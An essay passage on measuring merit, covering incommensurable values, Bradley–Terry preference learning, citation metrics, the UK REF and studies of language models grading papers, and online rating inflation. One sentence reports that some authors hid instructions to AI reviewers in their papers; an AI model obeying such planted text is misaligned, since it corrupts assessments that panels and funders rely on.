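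Okasha concludes that even when richer measurement works, it leaves many acceptable rules and no way to choose between them. A government could find a coherent formula for ranking nurses against mathematicians, but it could not show that the formula was the right one.

### Are some values incommensurable?

There may be no right formula for placing different kinds of contribution on one scale. Chang (2013), *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, opens by defining two things as incommensurable when they "lack a common measure". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* uses a stricter test, which requires that neither is better than the other and that they are not equally good.

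Joseph Raz describes a person choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist, neither of which seems better. If the two were equal, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, and it doesn't seem to be. Likewise, if the nurse's and the mathematician's contributions were equal, comforting one more patient would make the nurse's greater. Anyone who finds that absurd, but also thinks neither contributed more, holds a view that no pair of scores can express, because two scores are either unequal or equal, and the smallest addition to one breaks a tie.

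Derek Parfit gave the example of a poet and a novelist competing for a literary prize. Suppose neither is worse than the other. If a second poet enters who is slightly better than the first, the second poet is not necessarily better than the novelist.

Ruth Chang thinks two things can be comparable even if neither is better and they aren't equal. Her example is Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither was less creative than the other, but they worked in such different fields that it would be a mistake to call them equally creative. To show that they are still comparable, she imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the last, running from Michelangelo down to one who is plainly less creative than Mozart. If Mozart is comparable with that last sculptor, and one small step can't make two artists incomparable, then he is comparable with Michelangelo too. Chang calls the two artists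 "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

Other philosophers offer more ordinary explanations. Some say that one career is better, or the two are equal, and we don't know enough to tell. In that case, a better-informed judge, human or machine, might find the answer. John Broome and others say that "better" is vague in the way "bald" is. If they are right, more information wouldn't help, just as counting the hairs on a borderline bald man's head doesn't settle whether he is bald.

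An obvious reply to Raz is that people trade these goods off every day. Hospital boards choose between hiring nurses and paying for research, and students choose between nursing and mathematics. Elizabeth Anderson called the project of ranking all works of art "foolish, boring, and stultifying" and held that a comparison with no practical use is neither true nor false. Chang similarly replies to her that we sometimes do need to compare.

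This reply shows less than it seems to, because Raz agrees that people can choose between such options for good reasons. In his view, either choice is justified when neither option is worse. A board that hires a nurse this year and funds a mathematician next year has not contradicted itself, and its decisions need not imply that some amount of care is worth a given amount of knowledge.

There is a better argument for fixed rates. Somebody who gives up music for a slightly worse legal career, and then law for a slightly worse musical one, can end up worse off through a series of choices that each looked reasonable. One person can avoid this by sticking to a decision. An organisation that makes thousands of decisions through different officials may need a published exchange rate, even a somewhat arbitrary one. That justifies weights as a budgeting policy, but it gives nobody grounds to tell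 the mathematician that she has contributed less than the nurse. (Michael Walzer's view that different goods belong to separate spheres raises another question, about what success in one of them should entitle people to.)

### Judgments that resist specification

Some judgments are easy to specify. A courier firm can define a delivery as a parcel handed over at the right address. A publisher can plant 50 misprints in a text and count how many a proofreader finds. In both cases, people agree beforehand on what counts, they can settle each case by checking a record, and who did the work or why doesn't matter. Several kinds of merit lack at least one of these features.

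Dissent is hard to score because its worth depends on whether the dissenter had good reason, and the organisation that would have to judge this is often the one being criticised. On the evening before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch in January 1986, Roger Boisjoly and other engineers at the firm that made its boosters argued that it was too cold to fly. Managers overruled them, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off. Rewarding every warning would mean rewarding baseless ones, but rewarding only those that come true would have given the engineers nothing if the shuttle had survived, even though their evidence would have been just as good. Whistleblowing also involves conflicting duties, because leaking a file can both breach confidence and serve the public.

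Unpaid care leaves few records. Hours are the easiest thing to record, but they are a bad proxy for the value of care because they measure the burden on the carer. A daughter who takes twice as long to dress her father would score twice as much. He also values the help largely because it comes from his daughter, and a score would miss this if it gave a stranger equal credit for the same tasks and hours. Collecting better evidence would mean monitoring the family at home.

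Integrity is hard to measure because it consists largely of things people don't do. An accountant with a clean record may be honest, may never have had the chance to steal, or may have stolen without being caught. An employer could stage temptations, but once the staff suspected this, the test would measure their caution rather than their honesty.

Original work can fail to fit any standard written in advance. Software can measure how much a work differs from earlier ones, but nonsense differs from them too, and the criteria for telling the two apart come from work that people already admire. In 1917 the Society of Independent Artists in New York refused to exhibit a urinal that Marcel Duchamp had submitted under another name, although the society had promised to show anything by an artist who paid its fee. A rubric written the year before would have had no criterion for such a work, but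 many art historians now count it among the most influential of the twentieth century.

Motive affects merit rather than contribution. Suppose two people each give £1,000 to a food bank, one out of concern for the hungry and the other to impress a business partner. Each gift buys the same amount of food, so the contributions are equal, but most people would praise the first donor more. Bank records don't show motives, and asking about them would stop working as soon as the answers affected anyone's score, because both donors would then have a reason to say they cared about the hungry.

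### Can an AI learn merit from comparisons?

People judge originality and integrity all the time without a written rule. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that humans are far better at recognising acceptable behaviour than at describing their standards, and that this is why AI developers train language models on human judgments instead of trying to specify everything. The same approach could work for merit, with raters choosing which of two people contributed more and an AI learning to predict their choices.

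Developers commonly turn such choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model. Each person gets a score r, and the probability that a rater prefers A to B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If two people have equal scores, the model predicts that 50% of raters will prefer each. If their scores differ by 1.1, it predicts that 75% will prefer the higher-scoring person, and a gap of 2.2 raises that to 90%. If 75% of raters prefer Dana to Eli and 75% prefer Eli to Farah, the model puts Dana 2.2 above Farah and predicts that 90% will prefer Dana, even if nobody has compared the two.

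Pairwise comparison suits questions with a factual answer, such as which of two proofreaders missed fewer errors. Raters make mistakes, but with enough comparisons the mistakes tend to cancel out. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, a 2024 analysis, explains that this standard interpretation assumes each item has one true value and raters differ only because of their biases. Comparisons can also capture some standards that raters can't articulate, which may help with originality when the raters are experts. But they can't replace missing evidence. If raters see only two bank transfers of £1,000, comparing them reveals no more about the donors' motives than scoring them with a points table would.

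Disagreement about values is harder to deal with. Suppose 100 raters compare Nadia, who exposed wrongdoing at her agency, with Tom, a capable administrator there, and Greg, a slightly less capable one. All the raters agree on the facts, but 60 think Nadia did the public a great service, and rank her first, Tom second and Greg third. The other 40 think she betrayed her colleagues, and rank Tom first, Greg second and Nadia last.

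| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Nadia and Tom | 60 to 40 for Nadia |
| Nadia and Greg | 60 to 40 for Nadia |
| Tom and Greg | 100 to 0 for Tom |

A majority of raters rank Nadia first, so she beats both Tom and Greg in head-to-head comparisons. But if raters compare each pair equally often, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores put Tom first with 1.55, followed by Nadia with 1.24 and Greg with 0. The model predicts that 58% of raters would choose Tom over Nadia, although only 40% did.

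Tom wins because the model ranks people by the average share of comparisons they win, which is 70% for Tom, 60% for Nadia and 20% for Greg. This is equivalent to the Borda count, an old voting rule that gives candidates points for their place on each ballot. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proved that the model combines raters' judgements this way when raters differ in ways the data do not record. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that training methods built on the model therefore share the Borda count's known failures to respect majorities. Whistleblowers often attract both strong support and strong opposition, and according to Halpern and colleagues, the classic criticism of the Borda count is that it favours bland options over distinctive ones that divide people in this way.

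The result also depends on whether Greg is included. Without him, Nadia leads Tom by 60 to 40. Every rater places Greg below Tom, yet adding him moves Tom above Nadia, which violates Arrow's independence condition. Many AI developers replace the individual votes on each pair with the majority's choice before training. Doing so here would put Nadia first, so a step that looks like data cleaning would change the ranking.

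In practice, a scoring system must also score people whom no rater has seen, by applying one formula to features of their records. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that when this formula is a weighted sum of fixed features, the learned score can favour one option even though every rater prefers the other.

Asking each rater for more than one comparison would help. With only one each, an even split could mean that all the raters are indifferent or that two camps hold strong, opposite views. Under fairly mild assumptions, two comparisons per rater can be enough to identify the camps and their sizes. A scorer could then report that 60% of raters put Nadia first and 40% put her last, which would be more honest than reporting 1.24.

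A promotion committee that wants a single number must still choose how to combine the camps' values. Suppose one candidate is worth 2 to everyone, while another is worth 3 to half the raters and 1 to the rest. Averaging makes them equal, but multiplying one value from each half gives the first candidate 4 and the second 3. The comparisons can show how the raters divide, but the committee must decide how much that division should count against a candidate.

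## What has ranking researchers shown, and can AI do it better?

University promotion committees have had single-number scores to consult for decades, because scientists keep unusually good records of whose work they relied on. Research papers cite the earlier work they use, databases count the citations, and formulas turn the counts into scores for papers, journals and people. Researchers have also had a long time to study what those scores measure.

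### Counting citations

The best-known score for an individual researcher is the h-index, which the physicist Jorge Hirsch proposed in 2005. A researcher's h-index is the largest number h for which h of their papers have at least h citations each.

| Position | Asha's citations | Bruno's citations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 900 |
| 2 | 21 | 40 |
| 3 | 9 | 2 |
| 4 | 6 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 0 |

Asha's fourth paper has six citations and her fifth has four, so her h-index is 4. Bruno's is 2, although he has more than nine times as many citations in total. The index rewards steady output and barely reflects how important someone's best paper was. It also never falls, and it can't exceed the number of papers a person has published, so it favours people with long careers who publish a lot.

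A citation shows only that another author mentioned a paper. Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper suggesting a link between the MMR vaccine and autism has more than a thousand citations, most of them from authors who rejected it. A method can also become so familiar that people stop citing its inventor.

The h-index also doesn't adjust for shared work. Every author gets all of a paper's citations, so a physics paper with 3,000 authors adds to 3,000 records. In *The h-index is no longer an effective correlate of scientific reputation* (2021), Koltun and Hafner compared the index with scientific awards in four fields and found that the correlation had fallen substantially as authorship patterns changed. Dividing each paper's citations equally among its authors before calculating the index matched the awards better. However, an equal split is only a convention, and awards are themselves a proxy for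 merit.

The journal impact factor scores journals rather than people. A journal's impact factor for 2025 is the number of citations in 2025 to work it published in 2023 and 2024, divided by the number of articles it published in those two years. If 200 articles drew 1,000 citations, the impact factor is 5. Eugene Garfield devised it to choose journals for a citation database, but committees came to use it to judge papers and their authors.

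A journal's average citation count is a bad guide to any one paper because a few papers attract most of the citations. In 2009, the impact factor of *Acta Crystallographica A* jumped from about 2 to almost 50 because chemists were citing a single article about a widely used computer program, which for a while made other researchers who had published there look more distinguished.

Citation rates also differ between fields. The highest h-index Hirsch reported was 110 in physics, for the string theorist Edward Witten, and 191 in the life sciences, for the neuroscientist Solomon Snyder. The usual correction divides a paper's citations by the average for its field and year. A mathematics paper with 10 citations scores 2 if the average is 5, while a cell biology paper with 40 citations scores 1 if the average is 40. The score can show that a paper is unusual for its field, but not that a leading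 mathematician has contributed more than a leading biologist, because dividing by the average treats every field as worth the same.

*The Metric Tide* (2015), a British review chaired by James Wilsdon, compared a range of these indicators with experts' grades for individual papers. The two often differed, and the review concluded that the indicators could not replace the experts.

### The Matthew effect and citation cartels

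In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton described how eminent scientists get more credit than unknown ones for similar work. He called this the Matthew effect, after the Gospel passage in which those who have plenty receive more. Huber and colleagues tested it in *Nobel and Novice* (2022), using a finance paper by the Nobel laureate Vernon Smith and a little-known co-author. When reviewers saw only the co-author's name, 65% recommended rejection, compared with 48% when they saw no name and 23% when they saw only Smith's.

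A small early advantage in research funding can grow. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) compared young Dutch researchers whose grant applications fell just above or just below the cut-off. Their review scores were almost identical, but over the next eight years the winners received more than twice as much funding, partly because the losers applied less often. A system that scored researchers by their grants would treat most of that gap as a difference in merit.

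Some authors and journals form citation cartels, citing each other to raise their scores. In 2013 Thomson Reuters, which then published the impact factor, suspended four Brazilian medical journals after articles in some of them cited the others' recent papers in bulk. A government agency had been grading graduate programmes partly by the impact factors of the journals in which their students published, so editors had a strong reason to raise them. Ten years later Clarivate, which had taken over the business, left mathematics out of its annual list of highly cited researchers because the field is small enough for a few people citing each other to distort the results.

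### What the reformers wanted instead

Signatories of the 2013 San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA) agree not to use journal metrics to judge individual papers or scientists, or to decide whom to hire, promote or fund. The Leiden Manifesto, which five specialists in research metrics published in *Nature* in 2015, has ten broader principles. It says that numbers should support expert judgement rather than replace it, that researchers should be able to check the data about themselves, and that evaluators should judge individuals by reading their work. It also warns against false precision, such as when publishers quote impact factors to three decimal places.

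The Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment (CoARA) grew out of an agreement that European research organisations drew up in 2022. Its members promise to abandon inappropriate uses of the h-index and the impact factor and base assessments mainly on peer review. They also promise to recognise contributions beyond papers, such as data, software and mentoring.

These proposals all depend on experts having time to read and judging fairly. Reformers can underrate the advantage that anyone can recalculate a metric. A young researcher without influential friends can point to metrics when a committee prefers its own protégés.

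### How the REF grades research

Britain funds a national assessment of research, the Research Excellence Framework (REF), which ran in 2014 and 2021 and will run again in 2029. REF 2029's *Research Excellence Framework* describes the exercise as expert review by subject panels, with results that help allocate about £2 billion of public money a year.

In 2021, a group of 1,120 experts, most of them senior professors, assessed the papers, books and other outputs that universities had chosen to submit (Thelwall and Mohammadi, 2025, *Can Small and Reasoning Large Language Models Score Journal Articles*). They graded each output for originality, significance and rigour, from 1\* ("nationally recognised") to 4\* ("world leading"). Universities submitted about 186,000 outputs, so if two experts read each one, the average expert graded about 330. Outputs made up 60% of a department's result, and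 the rest came from its research environment and its influence outside academia.

The boundary between 3\* and 4\* matters most, because a 4\* output earns four times as much as a 3\* one and anything lower earns nothing. Suppose a department submits ten papers, five at 4\* and five at 3\*. If a 4\* paper earns one unit of funding, the department earns 5 + 5 × 0.25 = 6.25 units. If the panel mistakenly marks one of the 4\* papers as 3\*, the department earns 5.5 units, or 12% less. In a department with hundreds of papers, mistakes in opposite directions would largely cancel out.

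The REF publishes grades for departments rather than people, and the organisers deleted the 2021 grades for individual papers. But universities also review and grade their researchers' papers internally to decide which to submit, and they know who wrote each one. Langfeldt, Aksnes and colleagues (2026) note in *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* that departments may use such reviews when deciding appointments and promotions.

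The University of Bristol's *Report reveals potential of AI to help UK Higher Education sector* puts the cost of the 2021 exercise at about £471 million, an average of £3 million for each university. Most of this was spent by universities on preparing their submissions. The total is about 3% of the funding distributed over seven years on the basis of the results.

### How far do human reviewers agree?

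Co-authors at different universities sometimes submit the same paper to the REF, which gives a rough test of how consistently panels grade. Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues (2022), in *Can REF output quality scores be assigned by AI?*, estimated that the grades matched 86% of the time when one subject panel graded both submissions separately, but only about 54% of the time when panels in different subjects graded them.

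Two panels that each graded papers at random, giving 4\* to 50%, 3\* to 40% and 2\* to 10%, would agree on 42% of papers. Agreement of 54% is not far above that, although some of the disagreement is legitimate because subjects have different standards. For example, a paper on medical statistics may be routine for a statistician and very useful to a doctor.

A 2014 experiment in computer science found less agreement within a single field. The organisers of the NeurIPS machine-learning conference sent 166 papers to two separate committees. One committee rejected more than half of the papers that the other accepted, compared with the more than three-quarters expected by chance. Cortes and Lawrence's follow-up, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), found that reviewers' quality scores for the papers the conference accepted had no correlation with citations about seven years later.

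An AI system that reproduced REF grades perfectly would therefore repeat the panels' mistakes, and a system that disagreed with the panels might sometimes be right. Experiments that compare models with panels measure agreement, and nobody has a more authoritative set of grades to compare the models with.

### The 2022 experiment

Thelwall and colleagues did their study for the UK's funding bodies, who wanted to know whether software could do some of the grading. They had the panels' provisional grades for 148,977 journal articles. Their machine-learning system used about 1,000 features of each article, including its journal, its citations (adjusted for field and year), its authors' track record, and words from its title and abstract. In the main experiment, they trained the system on half of the older articles and used it to predict grades for the rest.

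The system did best in eight subjects, including clinical medicine, chemistry, physics and economics, where it predicted the panel's grade 65% to 72% of the time. In the arts and humanities, it did little better than guessing.

Even in the best subjects, where the correlation between universities' real and predicted average grades was between 0.66 and 0.91, the predictions would have changed the results of some small submissions by up to 25% on the machine-graded papers, or 8% once human grades for the other papers were included. They also tended to favour weaker submissions over stronger ones, presumably because uncertain predictions tend to be closer to the average. Thelwall and colleagues thought the shifts were much too large to be acceptable.

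They also tried a more cautious version, in which panels graded the hardest cases and the system predicted a grade only where its confidence was high. It could handle 3,688 articles with 85% accuracy, which would have saved the work of about 25 panellists in every 1,000. These were easy cases, such as a highly cited paper by a large team in a leading journal, which is probably 4\*, or an uncited paper by a new author working alone in an obscure journal, which is probably 1\* or 2\*. An important paper can look like the second kind, as Mendel's paper on peas would have.

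The words in titles and abstracts seem to have helped the predictions mainly by revealing the style of prestigious journals. Yet no journal with more than 50 submitted articles received the same grade for all of them. Relying on such a system would also encourage researchers to join large teams and try to publish in famous journals, which DORA's supporters had campaigned against. The study recommended more pilot tests and advised against using the predictions to decide grades.

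### Language models as assessors

An LLM judge can grade a paper without citation records. Researchers give it the paper and the REF's instructions to assessors, and it returns a grade with a written report.

Testing how well AI models rank papers is harder than it was in 2022, because the real grades for individual papers no longer exist. Researchers often give each paper the average grade of its department instead. If 90% of a department's papers were 4\* and 10% were 3\*, every paper from it counts as 3.9. The average hides differences within a department, so using it tends to understate how well a model ranks papers. It could also overstate the accuracy of a model that gives higher scores to the writing style of successful departments.

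Most of these studies report a Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 (exactly reversed) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.2 means that the model and the experts agree 57% of the time about which of two random papers is better. A correlation of 0.5 raises this to 67%, and 0.8 to 80%.

*In which fields can ChatGPT detect journal article quality?*, by Thelwall and Yaghi, compares ChatGPT 4o-mini's scores with departmental averages, using up to 200 papers from each of the REF's 34 subjects. The correlation was slightly negative in clinical medicine and elsewhere ranged from 0.08 in philosophy to 0.78 in psychology. Kousha, Thelwall and Gadd (2025) summarise the research up to late 2025 in *Can ChatGPT evaluate research environments?* and report that models matched the experts best on papers in health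 and the physical sciences, and worst on papers in the arts and humanities.

Thelwall and Mohammadi tested 13 models on 2,780 papers from six health and life science subjects. As benchmarks, they used departmental averages and grades that Thelwall had given every paper himself, although he isn't an expert in any of the six subjects. All the medium-sized and large models performed about equally well. Models that reasoned step by step had no clear advantage and took roughly five to ten times as long. Asking the same question five times and averaging the answers raised the correlation in all 16 comparisons.

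The models' grades were of little use on their own because they were bunched together. Langfeldt and colleagues gave 58 papers from one department at the University of Sheffield to two versions of ChatGPT and to Gemini 2.0 Flash, 30 times each. When Gemini received the papers as PDFs, it answered "3" on 95% of its 1,740 attempts. Because of the rare exceptions, the papers' average scores differed enough to rank them, and the rankings correlated moderately with the department's own ratings. But no range of model scores corresponded to a single human grade, so an assessor can learn almost nothing from a score of 3.05 without comparing it with the other papers' scores.

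The written reports showed why low grades were rare. A human reviewer said that one study's findings could be useful where the study took place but were unlikely to matter elsewhere. Gemini praised the same paper's "international excellence in addressing a crucial issue". Papers tend to present their topics as important, and the models generally accepted that. A specialist also knows which topics the rest of the field has stopped caring about. The models' reports were also long and repetitive (ChatGPT wrote 800 words about one 180-word abstract), and they suggested improvements to papers that had already been published.

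### Grading a paper from its abstract

The models do about as well with only the title and abstract as with the whole paper. Thelwall had earlier given ChatGPT 51 of his own papers and found that scores based on the title and abstract alone correlated with his own grades at 0.67, more strongly than scores based on the full text. Langfeldt and colleagues found that no format was consistently best, but the complete PDF, the only one with all the text, figures and references, gave one of the lowest correlations. They conclude that the models are guessing the grade rather than evaluating the research.

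An abstract can indicate how ambitious a study is, which methods it used and what its authors say they found. It seldom reveals that a control group was badly chosen or that a proof skips a case. Rigour is one of the REF's three criteria, and a model that sees only the abstract has to infer it from how the authors describe their work. When Langfeldt and colleagues gave ChatGPT only abstracts, it sometimes criticised papers for leaving out details that were in the full text.

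There are less damning explanations. Older models often lose track of information in long documents, so they may have been unable to use the full text. Langfeldt and colleagues suggest that they might also mistake a paper's criticisms of earlier work for flaws in the paper itself. The papers had already passed peer review, and their authors had put them forward as some of their best, so few can have had a fatal flaw. In that case, an abstract may contain most of what separates a good paper from an excellent one. Tired panellists with 330 outputs to grade may also rely on abstracts.

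To test directly whether an AI judge evaluates the research itself, researchers could damage the study, for example by removing the control group, without changing the abstract, and see whether the judge lowers its grade. LLM judges did badly on a similar test when Chen and colleagues gave them edited scientific claims. They usually kept their verdict after edits that should have changed it.

These limits may not be permanent. The models in the paper-scoring tests date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, and current ones are far better at working through long technical documents. Some evidence of improvement already exists for another part of the REF, the statements in which departments describe their research environment. Kousha and colleagues had ChatGPT 4o-mini score 1,872 of these statements, and its scores had a correlation above 0.7 with the panel scores in 14 of the 34 subjects.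 In communication and library studies, which had 58 statements, ChatGPT 5 reached 0.82, compared with 0.67 for the older model.

However, environment statements may be an unusually favourable test for AI. Kousha and colleagues cite a study in which the topics that departments wrote about accounted for 59% of the variation in panels' scores. Panels in 2014 complained about the difficulty of "separating quality in research environment from quality in writing about it". A language model could match the panels closely by responding to the same prose, in which case universities could use another model to write statements that score well.

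### What academics think of AI assessment

Richard Watermeyer of the University of Bristol and three colleagues wrote *REF-AI. Exploring the potential of generative AI for REF2029* (2025) for Research England, one of the REF's funders. They studied 16 universities, interviewed 16 pro vice-chancellors and surveyed nearly 400 academics and professional staff.

Most respondents strongly opposed every use of AI that the survey asked about. Two-thirds strongly disagreed with universities using it to help assess outputs internally, and three-quarters strongly disagreed with REF panels using it on outputs, according to Times Higher Education's *Most academics strongly opposed to using AI in REF 2029* (2025). The most popular use, helping universities develop case studies of their impact, had 23% support. Opposition was concentrated in the arts, humanities and social sciences, and among people who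 didn't use AI. The pattern by subject fits the evidence that models agree least with experts in the arts and humanities. Opposition among non-users is harder to interpret, since people may reject AI because they don't know it or avoid it because they already object to it.

Watermeyer argues that AI could make the REF cheaper and fairer. Staff at newer universities, which have less money to spend on preparing for it, were more enthusiastic than average. But some universities were already building their own tools to review and score research, and universities that can't afford one may fall further behind. The report therefore recommends national rules and suggests a shared platform that every university could use. Preparation accounts for most of the cost, so the savings would have to come mainly from there, and they would still be possible if the panels didn't use AI.

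Reviewers also face a surge in new papers, which AI has made much easier to produce. In October 2026 arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before peer review, limited each person to two submissions a month. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), which announced the limit, describes it as a stopgap. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Submissions still rose to 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

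A long publication list is now weaker evidence of work than it used to be, and the citations in every extra paper can raise somebody's h-index. The REF is partly protected because it limits how much each department can submit. In 2021 the limit was an average of 2.5 outputs per full-time researcher, so a department gained nothing by writing ten more insubstantial papers. Polished abstracts have also become easy to produce, which is a problem for any judge that relies on them. Some authors have even hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their papers.

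### The rules for 2029

REF 2029 (2026) published its final guidance for universities and criteria for panels on 11 November 2026. Salmon (2026) reports in *An emerging consensus on the need to do the next REF differently?* that panellists may not upload submissions to an AI tool or use AI to generate judgements of quality. Roberts (2026) explains in *Final REF 2029 guidance arrives* that they may use AI only for internal administration. Citation data has a larger role. Panels in medicine, the life sciences, the physical sciences and engineering will use it, though not all in the same way. Only one social science panel and no arts and humanities panels will use it.

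A physicist on a panel is therefore allowed to look up how often a paper has been cited, but not to ask a model how good it is. That rule is hard to defend on accuracy alone, since Thelwall and Mohammadi report that ChatGPT's scores track expert judgement better than citation indicators do in most fields. But anyone can check a citation count, and assessors have had decades to learn what it leaves out. An LLM's grade comes with several paragraphs of confidently worded reasons, which a busy panellist may find harder to discount than a citation percentile.

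Confidentiality is a weaker reason for a permanent ban, because many of the models that Thelwall and Mohammadi tested can run offline on modest computers. The restrictions on panellists also don't stop a university from using AI to choose which papers to submit, so a model can influence the outcome before any panel meets. At a conference in December, Watermeyer and Wilsdon suggested that the ban would become harder to sustain.

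Catriona Firth, an official at Research England, told the same conference that the REF was "not the place to experiment" with AI because so much money was at stake. Times Higher Education's *REF 'not the place' to experiment with AI assessment* (2026) has the fuller quotation. She did not rule out changes after 2029, provided that any new method had first proved to be "not just robust, but also widely perceived to be robust". Salmon reports that she thought perceptions could be a bigger obstacle than the models' ability.

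The 2029 exercise could supply the evidence for the first half of that condition. After panels grade papers as usual, researchers could run models on the same papers in a secure setting and check whether a model agrees with a panel as often as two groups of panellists agree with each other. The organisers would have to keep the grades for individual papers long enough to make the comparison.

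## What do ratings by customers and peers measure?

Customers rate drivers, cleaners and freelance programmers, and people who write free software often rate each other. A rating takes a few seconds to give, and platforms combine thousands of them into scores that can determine who gets the next job.

### From single ratings to a score

The simplest score is an average, but even an average involves choices. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020) describe a large online labour market where employers rate workers from 1 to 5 on six qualities. Skills and quality of work count for 20% each, and availability, keeping to schedule, communication and cooperation for 15% each. The platform weights each job by its price. A worker with five stars for a $900 job and one star for a $100 job averages 4.6 rather than 3, so employers with low-priced jobs have little influence on the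 score.

Another approach gives more weight to raters who are themselves well rated. PageRank, the algorithm behind Google's original search engine, ranks web pages this way by treating each link as an endorsement. Suppose three programmers endorse each other's work. Hana endorses Ivo and Jess, Ivo endorses only Jess, and Jess endorses only Hana. Each person passes on their whole score, divided equally among the people they endorse:

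Hana = Jess

Ivo = ½ × Hana

Jess = ½ × Hana + Ivo

If the scores must add up to 1, the only solution is 0.4 for Hana, 0.2 for Ivo and 0.4 for Jess. Ivo and Jess each endorse one person, but Jess's endorsement is worth twice as much because her own score is twice as high.

This method is vulnerable to cartels like those some journals have formed with citations. If Ivo and Jess endorse only each other, they end up with 0.5 each and Hana gets nothing. PageRank's standard remedy is to divide a fixed part of the total, often 15%, equally among everyone, but that raises Hana's score to just 0.05. *Designing Reputation Systems for Manufacturing Data Trading Markets* (2025) describes EigenTrust as applying PageRank's principles to trust. EigenTrust can give that fixed part to members the operator trusts from the start, and Hana would get 0.15 if she were the only such member. However, the operator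 then has to know whom to trust before the ratings come in.

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, adds points up instead of averaging them. An answer has traditionally earned its author 10 points for each upvote and another 15 if the asker accepts it. An answer to a common beginner's question might get 300 upvotes, worth 3,000 points, while a brilliant answer to an obscure question might get 12 upvotes and be accepted, earning 135 points. The first answer helped more people, so the difference may be a fair measure of contribution, but it is poor evidence of who is the better programmer.

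These scores are crude, but strangers rely on them when they trade. On eBay and Amazon, sellers with better reputations get higher prices. *Dealing with Uncertainty* (2021) examines online markets for illegal drugs, where sellers are anonymous and a cheated buyer can't go to court. Sellers who had to open a new account lost their old rating, and the researchers used these resets to estimate how ratings affect the price a seller can charge. Their results support earlier findings that reputation helps sustain trade without legal enforcement.

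### Why almost everyone has five stars

The median seller on eBay has 100% positive feedback, and a seller with 98% is in the bottom tenth. Ratings in the labour market that Filippas and colleagues studied used to vary more. At the start of 2007, employers gave five stars to 33% of jobs, and the average rating was 3.74. By May 2016, they gave five stars to 85%, and the average was 4.85. Ratings also rose in all four other marketplaces for which the researchers could get data over time, including a home-sharing site.

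Ratings may have risen because workers improved or bad ones left, or because employers' standards fell. To find out, Filippas and colleagues looked for other evidence of how satisfied the same employers were. For a time, the platform asked employers privately whether they would hire the worker again, and promised not to show the answer to workers or other employers. About 15% said "probably not" or "definitely not", but fewer than 4% of public ratings were three stars or less. Of the employers who would definitely not rehire the worker, 28% gave at least four stars in public. Over nine months, private scores fell while public scores for the same jobs rose slightly.

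Written reviews covered a much longer period. The researchers trained a model to predict star ratings from the words of early reviews, then applied it to later ones. Average ratings in this comparison rose by 0.90 stars, from 3.96 to 4.86, but the model predicted an average of only 4.25 for the later reviews. More positive wording therefore accounts for 0.29 stars of the rise, and the other 0.61, or about 68%, is inflation.

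That estimate assumes that reviewers' words kept their meaning. If written praise also became more extravagant, inflation accounts for even more of the rise. Inflation also shows up without a model, since employers who called the work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015. In the version of their article published in 2022, Filippas and colleagues attribute "much of" the increase to inflation.

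Their explanation is that a bad rating also has a cost for the person who gives it. In their model, an employer reports bad work honestly only if

b > c × Δw

where b is the benefit the employer gets from telling the truth, Δw is the pay the worker would lose, and c is the share of that loss that the employer feels, whether through guilt or fear of reprisal. The platform provided a test in March 2015, when it began publishing workers' average private scores. It updated each average only after five new ratings, so that workers couldn't tell who had given which. Private scores started rising immediately, although the tone of the written reviews changed little. Since workers could hardly retaliate against an employer they couldn't identify, Filippas and colleagues conclude that employers did not want to damage the workers' prospects.

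When an employer gives a worker a good rating out of kindness after a failed job, everyone else's good ratings become less informative. Suppose half the workers on a platform are skilled and succeed at 80% of jobs, while the other half succeed at 20%. If every employer is honest, a worker with a good rating on their last job has an 80% chance of being skilled. If employers also give good ratings for half of the failed jobs, the chance drops to 60%. If they give good ratings for every job, it drops to 50%, the same as for a worker picked at random. Employers have more reason to be kind when ratings matter more, so a platform that relies on a useful score can make it less useful.

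### Race, gender and the rating scale

Customers' prejudices can also affect scores. Brookings' *How customer feedback surveys perpetuate workplace inequality* describes a study that found evidence that customers of a nationwide American restaurant chain discriminated against workers by race and gender. A gap in ratings alone does not prove discrimination, because the service may have differed.

In a 2025 article in *Nature*, Tristan Botelho and three colleagues studied a natural experiment in which a home-services platform suddenly replaced its five-star scale with thumbs up or thumbs down, without announcing the change. As the researchers explain in *A Simple Way to Reduce Racial Discrimination in Online Ratings*, the platform used ratings to calculate pay, and under the old scale non-white workers earned 91 cents for every dollar white workers earned.

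Rice Business' *Thumbs Up* describes data on 100,759 jobs and nearly 70,000 ratings in the United States and Canada. Non-white workers averaged 4.72 stars and white workers 4.79. After the switch from stars to thumbs, the shares of positive ratings were almost the same, at 95.9% for white workers and 95.4% for non-white workers. The income gap between the two groups disappeared among workers who joined after the switch.

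The platform changed its question as well as its scale. The Rotman School of Management, where two of the researchers work, reports that the new version asked only whether customers would use the contractor again. The field data can't show which change mattered, but the researchers also ran experiments in which participants rated identical work. On the five-star scale, people who were reluctant to acknowledge racial inequality were more likely to give non-white workers low ratings. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down scale reduced this effect, and so did telling people using five stars to consider only whether the work was good or bad. This suggests that the effect depends more on the decision raters think they are making than on the number of options.

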